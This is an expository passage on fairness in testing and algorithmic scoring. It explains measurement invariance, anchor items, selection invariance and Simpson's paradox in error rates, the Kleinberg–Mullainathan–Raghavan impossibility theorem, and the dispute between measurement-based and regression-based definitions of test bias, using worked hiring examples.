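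These results follow largely from how Kraus and Kern generated the data. Every simulated indicator had the same loading and the same intercept in both groups, so there was no measurement bias to correct. The groups differed only in their true costs, and the group-specific model removed that difference. The simulations therefore show the downside of correcting for measurement bias when there is none, but not which approach is better when the indicators are biased.

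Kraus and Kern then used about 48,000 synthetic patient records from Obermeyer's team. They estimated health from six indicators, such as blood pressure and the number of chronic diseases, and the previous year's costs from 13 kinds of spending. The choice of cost estimate hardly mattered. The mean squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with the group-overarching estimate and 1.008 with the group-specific one, and for white patients it was about 0.575 with either. The gap between Black and white patients was far larger than the difference between the two estimates. Even with the group-overarching estimate, Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

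#### How anchors separate bias from real differences

Neither approach suits an employer who has some biased indicators and some sound ones. Suppose the work sample has four equally informative exercises, two on paper and two on the unfamiliar software, all with a loading of 1. A applicants are on average 4 points more able than B applicants, and the software lowers each B applicant's score by another 5 points on each exercise that uses it. The groups' averages then differ by 4 points on each paper exercise and 9 on each software exercise.

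| Factor model | Estimated gap in ability | Estimates for B, relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters for both groups | 6.5 | 2.5 points too low |
| Separate scale for each group | 0 | 4 points too high |
| Paper exercises as anchors | 4 | Correct |
| Software exercises as anchors | 9 | 5 points too low |

The group-overarching model averages the four gaps and treats part of the software's effect as a lack of ability. The group-specific model removes the software's effect along with the real difference. If the employer holds the intercepts of the paper exercises equal across groups and lets those of the software exercises differ, the paper exercises determine the gap in ability and the remaining 5 points appear as bias. Kraus and Kern did not test this third option. The last row shows that using the wrong anchors can be worse than using none.

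Using the correction raises a legal problem. Booth and colleagues note that the American Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores by demographic group, which would probably rule out separate intercepts as well as separate scales when scoring applicants. An employer could still use the anchored model to find the biased exercises, and then drop them or give them to everyone on paper.

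### Which test finds which fault

The table compares three kinds of test on the four sources of unfairness, with measurement bias split between predictors and outcome.

| Source of unfairness | Invariance tests on the inputs | Score or decision, matched on an independent measure (DAF) | Errors against the recorded outcome (FairTree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement bias in a predictor | Detect it, unless all indicators share the bias | Detects it if it affects scores | Detects it if it makes predictions of the outcome wrong on average for a group |
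| Measurement bias in the outcome | Miss it, unless the outcome has several indicators to test | Detects it if the model has learned it | Misses it if the model reproduces it, and can wrongly suggest that a fair score is biased |
| Omitted relevant variable | Miss it, because every included variable can be invariant | Detects it only if the independent measure covers the missing quality | Detects it if it makes predictions of the outcome wrong on average for a group |
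| Irrelevant variable | Detect it only if it distorts some indicators more than others | Detects it if the groups differ on it | Misses it if it predicts a biased outcome |
| Proxy for a protected attribute | Miss it, because they do not examine the model's weights | Detects unequal scores, but not which variable causes them | Misses it if it helps the model reproduce a biased outcome |
| **Data needed** | Group membership and several indicators of each construct, some of them known to be sound | Group membership, scores, and a reliable, unbiased measure that is not built from the model's inputs | Predictions, recorded outcomes and the characteristics to search |

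## Why equal measurement, equal prediction and equal error rates conflict

Suppose the employer has replaced the software, found sound anchors and shown that the work sample satisfies strict invariance. Two equally able applicants now have the same chance of passing, whatever their group. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) prove that such a test still generally makes mistakes more often in one group than in the other if the groups differ in ability and the test is imperfect. They report that several colleagues they asked believed the error rates would be equal.

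The missing property is called *selection invariance*, which means that the test's sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values are the same in both groups. An applicant counts as suitable if their ability, θ, is above some threshold. These rates are measured against true suitability, so bias in recorded outcomes cannot explain a difference between groups.

### From equal treatment to unequal error rates

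The argument has four premises:

- The test satisfies strict invariance.
- One group has higher average ability. In the simplest case, ability follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each group.
- The test contains some random error.
- The employer applies one cutoff to everyone.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are therefore higher in the more able group, and specificity and negative predictive value are higher in the less able group.

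Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with two groups, H and L, whose members all have an ability of either 1 or 2. Anyone above 0 is suitable, so the only possible mistake is to reject someone. The test score is ability plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and people who score below 0 fail. In both groups, 16% of people with an ability of 1 fail and 2% of people with an ability of 2 do. But 80% of L have an ability of 1 and 20% an ability of 2, and in H it is the other way round. The rates of wrong rejection are

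L: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 13%,

H: 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.02 ≈ 5%.

Suitable members of L are more than twice as likely to fail as suitable members of H, even though nobody in L would have had a better chance of passing if they had belonged to H.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. In the paper's comparison, 50 women and 50 men apply for public jobs. The police hire 80% of applicants of either sex, and the fire department hires 30%. If 40 women and 10 men apply to the police and the rest apply to the fire department, 35 women and 20 men get jobs. Levels of ability work like the two departments. More of L's suitable members are just above the threshold, where a little bad luck is enough to make them fail.

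For normal distributions, the proof needs only one derivative. As a group's average ability rises, the logarithm of its positive predictive value changes at the rate

(average θ of accepted, suitable people − average θ of all accepted people)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of ability. This is positive, because leaving out the unsuitable people raises the average. For sensitivity, the second term is the average θ of all suitable people. The difference is again positive, because abler people pass more often.

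The earlier example of random error shows how large the differences can be. Ability θ averages 0 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Anyone with θ above 0 is suitable, and anyone who scores above 0 gets a job. The table gives the four rates for a test with a reliability of 0.8 and for one twice as long, with a reliability of 0.89.

| Quantity | A, reliability 0.8 | B, reliability 0.8 | A, reliability 0.89 | B, reliability 0.89 |
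|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Specificity | 85% | 93% | 89% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 67% | 89% | 76% |
| Negative predictive value | 85% | 96% | 89% | 97% |

Which group seems worse off depends on which applicants one counts. With the shorter test, the employer rejects 22% of suitable B applicants and 15% of suitable A applicants, which looks unfair to B. But 15% of the A applicants it rejects are suitable, compared with 4% of the B applicants it rejects, which looks unfair to A. Of the applicants it hires, a third of those from B and 15% of those from A are unsuitable.

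Borsboom and colleagues ran simulations with the same difference in average ability, selecting the top 5% or 25% of two equally large groups. They varied the test's reliability from 0.70 to 1. Sensitivity differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and positive predictive value by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable. Specificity and negative predictive value differed less, with serious gaps only when the test selected 25%. As in the table, raising the test's reliability narrowed the gap in positive predictive value much more than the gap in sensitivity.

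### Which premises can change

The conflict disappears if ability has the same distribution in both groups. Passing an invariance test does not show that the distributions are the same, because strict invariance allows the groups to differ in the average and variance of ability. Borsboom and colleagues also warn that the groups in a real selection may not differ in ability, in which case unequal error rates need another explanation.

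The original proof's assumptions of normality and linearity can be relaxed. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, require only that abler people are more likely to pass and that ability has a *log-concave* distribution, which means the logarithm of its density curves downward or is straight. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify. If the upper tail is exponential, however, suitable people have the same distribution of ability in both groups, so sensitivity is equal, though the positive predictive values still differ.

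The result can reverse when ability is distributed differently. Suppose that 90% of group L have an ability of −0.9 and 10% have an ability of 2, and that everyone in H is 1 point higher, at 0.1 or 3. The suitable members of L are all at 2 and almost never fail a test whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. About 38% of H's suitable members fail, because most of them are barely above the threshold. Here the less able group has the higher sensitivity, so an employer cannot assume the usual direction without checking how ability is distributed.

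Heesen and Romeijn also correct the original result for groups with unequal spreads. What matters is

(μ_g − θ_c)/σ_g,

the distance from the suitability threshold θ_c to the group's average, in units of the group's own standard deviation. The more variable group has the higher sensitivity and positive predictive value if its distance is at least as large as the other group's. It has the higher specificity and negative predictive value if its distance is no larger. The 2008 paper had the second part the wrong way round, and its condition was right only for a threshold of 0. The main conclusion survives the correction, because at least one of these pairs of rates must differ.

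#### A more precise test

A perfectly reliable test would make no mistakes in either group. The SAT's reliability is often above 0.9 in the general population, but it is lower among applicants to a single college. Students choose where to apply partly by their expected scores, so these applicants differ less in ability than students in general, while the test's measurement error stays the same. If a test has a reliability of 0.95 in the population and the variance of ability among a college's applicants is a fifth of the population's, its reliability among them is 0.79.

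Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions of suitable difficulty to applicants who score near the cutoff. Most mistakes happen there, so a few extra questions could do more good than a longer test for everyone. They call this the "dog bone" method, after the shape of a scatterplot that is narrow in the middle. The method treats equally able people alike and does not use group membership. It would reduce the differences between the groups' error rates without eliminating them, and they leave open how many extra questions are needed.

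#### A separate cutoff for each group

An employer could instead keep the test and change B's cutoff. The next table uses the shorter test and compares A with B at two cutoffs, one lowered until B's sensitivity equals A's and the other raised until B's positive predictive value equals A's.

| Quantity | A, cutoff 0 | B, cutoff −0.16 | B, cutoff 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job at θ = 0.25 | 69% | 79% | 34% |
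| Sensitivity | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| Specificity | 85% | 89% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| Negative predictive value | 85% | 97% | 91% |

Each adjustment equalizes one rate but widens the gap in another. Equalizing sensitivity widens the gap in positive predictive value from 18 to 25 points, and equalizing positive predictive value means rejecting almost half of B's suitable applicants. Both adjustments also treat equally able people from the two groups differently. Borsboom and colleagues write as if separate cutoffs could achieve selection invariance, but no cutoff for B would make all four rates equal here. A more general theorem, which computer scientists proved eight years later, explains why.

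### The impossibility theorem in machine learning

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study scores that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
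- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The first condition is a strict form of sufficiency, and the other two are a weaker form of separation. By the theorem, a score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

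The proof is short. Let p be the share of a group with the outcome, y the average score of those people and x the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

p = (1 − p)x + py.

If half of group A would be good workers, then x + y = 1. If a fifth of group B would be good workers, then 4x + y = 1. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

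The theorem applies to any scoring method, including one that uses group membership. A score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The dispute over COMPAS arose from this conflict.

Heesen and Romeijn compare this machine-learning theorem with the older psychometric result, which the computer scientists did not discuss. The theorem shows that some condition must fail, but an organisation can choose which. For example, it could insist on equal sensitivity and specificity and accept unequal predictive values. The psychometric result leaves less choice. If the test measures ability equally well in both groups, the employer uses one cutoff, and the groups differ only in average ability, then all four rates generally differ between the groups.

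The two results also concern different facts. Kleinberg and colleagues divide people by an outcome, which in the COMPAS data is a new arrest, and their theorem doesn't involve a construct, the underlying trait that the outcome is meant to measure. If two groups commit crimes equally often but police catch a larger share of offenders in one, the arrest rates differ and the theorem rules out a score that satisfies all three conditions for arrests. A score for actual offending could still satisfy them, so part of the apparently unavoidable conflict may come from using arrest records to measure offending.

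#### Why separation is not the absence of DIF

Separation concerns people with the same outcome, while the absence of DIF concerns people of equal ability. Either condition can hold without the other.

These criteria conflict partly because a yes-or-no outcome puts people of very different ability into one category. When the employer used a single cutoff of 0, applicants of equal ability had equal chances, so the decision had no DIF. It still violated separation, with a sensitivity of 85% in A and 78% in B, even though the calculation used true suitability as the outcome. Lowering B's cutoff to −0.16 made sensitivity equal, as equal opportunity requires, but introduced DIF in B's favour.

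A finer outcome does not solve the problem if it contains random error, as the assessors' ratings did earlier. Suppose the employer hires every applicant for a trial period, and supervisors' ratings equal ability plus random error, with the same reliability as the test (0.8). Among workers with the same rating, those from B scored on average 0.2 points lower on the test.

Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that studies comparing only observed measures cannot, in general, show whether a test has measurement bias. Unequal true positive rates give an auditor a reason to look for measurement bias, but they don't prove that it exists.

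### Equal measurement against equal prediction

If the employer also compared applicants with the same test result in this trial, B applicants' ratings would be 0.2 points lower than A applicants' on average. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased in B's favour, while the comparison of workers with equal ratings suggests a bias against B. Both comparisons use the same data, and neither the test nor the ratings are biased.

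The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in the 1990s that this conflict is general. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis he supervised, describes his results for a test and an outcome that both depend on one latent variable, such as ability. If both measures are strictly invariant, the regression lines have equal slopes only if the variance of ability is the same in both groups. If that variance were 1 in A and 0.5 in B, with the same random error, the slopes in the example would be 0.8 and 0.67.

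In *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998), Millsap proved that when the slopes are equal, regression lines can have different intercepts even if measurement is invariant. The group with the higher average ability then has the higher intercept, whether a researcher predicts outcomes from test results or test results from outcomes. Researchers can therefore check the data by running the regression in both directions. If the group with the higher intercept in one direction has the lower one in the other, invariant measurement with a single latent variable cannot explain the data.

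Even when a test and an outcome are both sound, the line that predicts the outcome from the test score will generally differ between groups. The main exceptions are when the test is perfectly reliable or the groups have the same distribution of ability.

#### Repairing prediction with biased items

Conversely, if the groups differ in average ability and the prediction lines coincide, the test or the outcome must have measurement bias. Borsboom and colleagues, crediting Millsap, point out that a developer can therefore make a test fair in Cleary's sense by adding items that are biased against the lower-scoring group.

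Suppose the employer's test result is the average of four exercises, and the employer replaces one exercise with a version that lowers every B applicant's score on it by 1 point but is otherwise identical. B applicants' test results fall by 0.25 points. The best prediction of a worker's rating is now 0.8 times the test result in both groups, so the 0.2-point difference disappears. But a B applicant with an ability of 0.25 now has a 50% chance of scoring above 0 on the test, while an equally able A applicant has a 69% chance. An analyst who relied on Cleary's method would approve the altered test and reject the original, which was sound.

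Some biased tests do not predict equally well for both groups. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019), the analysis of SAT scores described earlier, summarises Millsap's work as showing that if average ability differs between groups, a lack of measurement invariance implies predictive invariance. That claim is too strong, because if the new exercise lowered B applicants' scores by 2 points instead of 1, the test would underpredict their ratings by 0.2 and neither kind of invariance would hold.

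Their own data also count against the summary. They rejected measurement invariance for the SAT's mathematics section in 184 of 247 comparisons of Black and white students, and ordinary regressions had significantly different intercepts for the two groups in 153. At least 90 comparisons must therefore have shown both problems.

### Which invariance should define bias

Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that psychologists ignored Millsap's proof. The 1999 edition of the testing *Standards* described equal regression lines as one broadly accepted definition of an unbiased test. A year later, Hunter and Schmidt declared test bias "scientifically dead" as an issue, because studies hardly ever found violations of predictive invariance. Borsboom replies that if the groups differ in ability, the lack of violations suggests that the tests are biased. He adds that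 well-known books on intelligence differences between races and nations relied on group comparisons without ever testing measurement invariance.

The strongest reason to prioritize measurement invariance is that, when groups differ in ability, predictive invariance can require a test that gives equally able people different scores. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts give two further reasons. First, predictive invariance depends on which outcome researchers choose and when they measure it, so a test might be fair for first-year grades and unfair for graduation. Second, reversing the regression can reverse the conclusion about fairness, as in the trial. A measurement model avoids this because it specifies that ability produces the score.

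The point about the choice of outcome matters less to an employer who is filling one job and wants to know who will do it well. Measurement invariance also depends on the choice of anchors, which the employer cannot verify from the test results alone.

Defenders of predictive invariance start from the decisions a test is used to make. In a comment published with Borsboom's article, Michael Kane of the National Conference of Bar Examiners called predictive invariance "a major issue in itself" for tests that decide who gets a job or a college place. He objected that Borsboom ignored the social, political and ethical problems that arise when such a test predicts differently for different groups. A college that admits students whose grades it has overestimated may see more of them drop out, even if the test measured their ability correctly.

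Aguinis and Culpepper connect predictive invariance with equal treatment. If two applicants have the same SAT score but different expected grades, a college that treats their scores as equivalent misjudges at least one of them. The 2014 *Standards* and the 2018 principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, which guide American employers, still define predictive bias by comparing regression lines. Some defenders of this definition also argue that a college can only use observed scores. Culpepper and colleagues answer that a college needs to know why the observed predictions differ before it can fix them, and that a latent-variable model can help explain why.

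How much the conflict matters in practice depends on its size. Sočan calculates how much expected ability can differ between two people from different groups who have the same total score, when loadings and intercepts are equal across the groups. If the test's reliability is the same in both groups and at least 0.7, and the groups' averages differ by no more than half a standard deviation, the gap is at most 0.15 standard deviations. He tentatively treats gaps below 0.2 as negligible.

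Unequal reliability can make the gap larger than that limit. In Slovenian data on a ten-question resilience scale, people with more education averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher, and the scale was slightly less reliable for them (0.79 against 0.84). The gap exceeded 0.2 only among people who scored 12 or less out of 40, which is the range a clinic would look at to find people with very low resilience.

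A clinic can reduce such errors by taking group membership into account, but the same correction is much harder to defend in hiring. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts quote the statistician Howard Wainer on the difference: "Measurements must be as accurate as possible. Contests must be as fair as possible." Doctor and patient both want the best estimate in a diagnosis, but it would be wrong to rank one job applicant below another with the same score because of group membership.

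The three researchers tend to agree with Wainer, and they say their reasons are ethical. They also describe how this choice may harm the lower-scoring group. If more of its accepted members turn out to be unsuitable, colleagues may notice and become prejudiced against the whole group. This prejudice could hold back the group's later applicants and widen the difference in ability that caused the unequal error rates.
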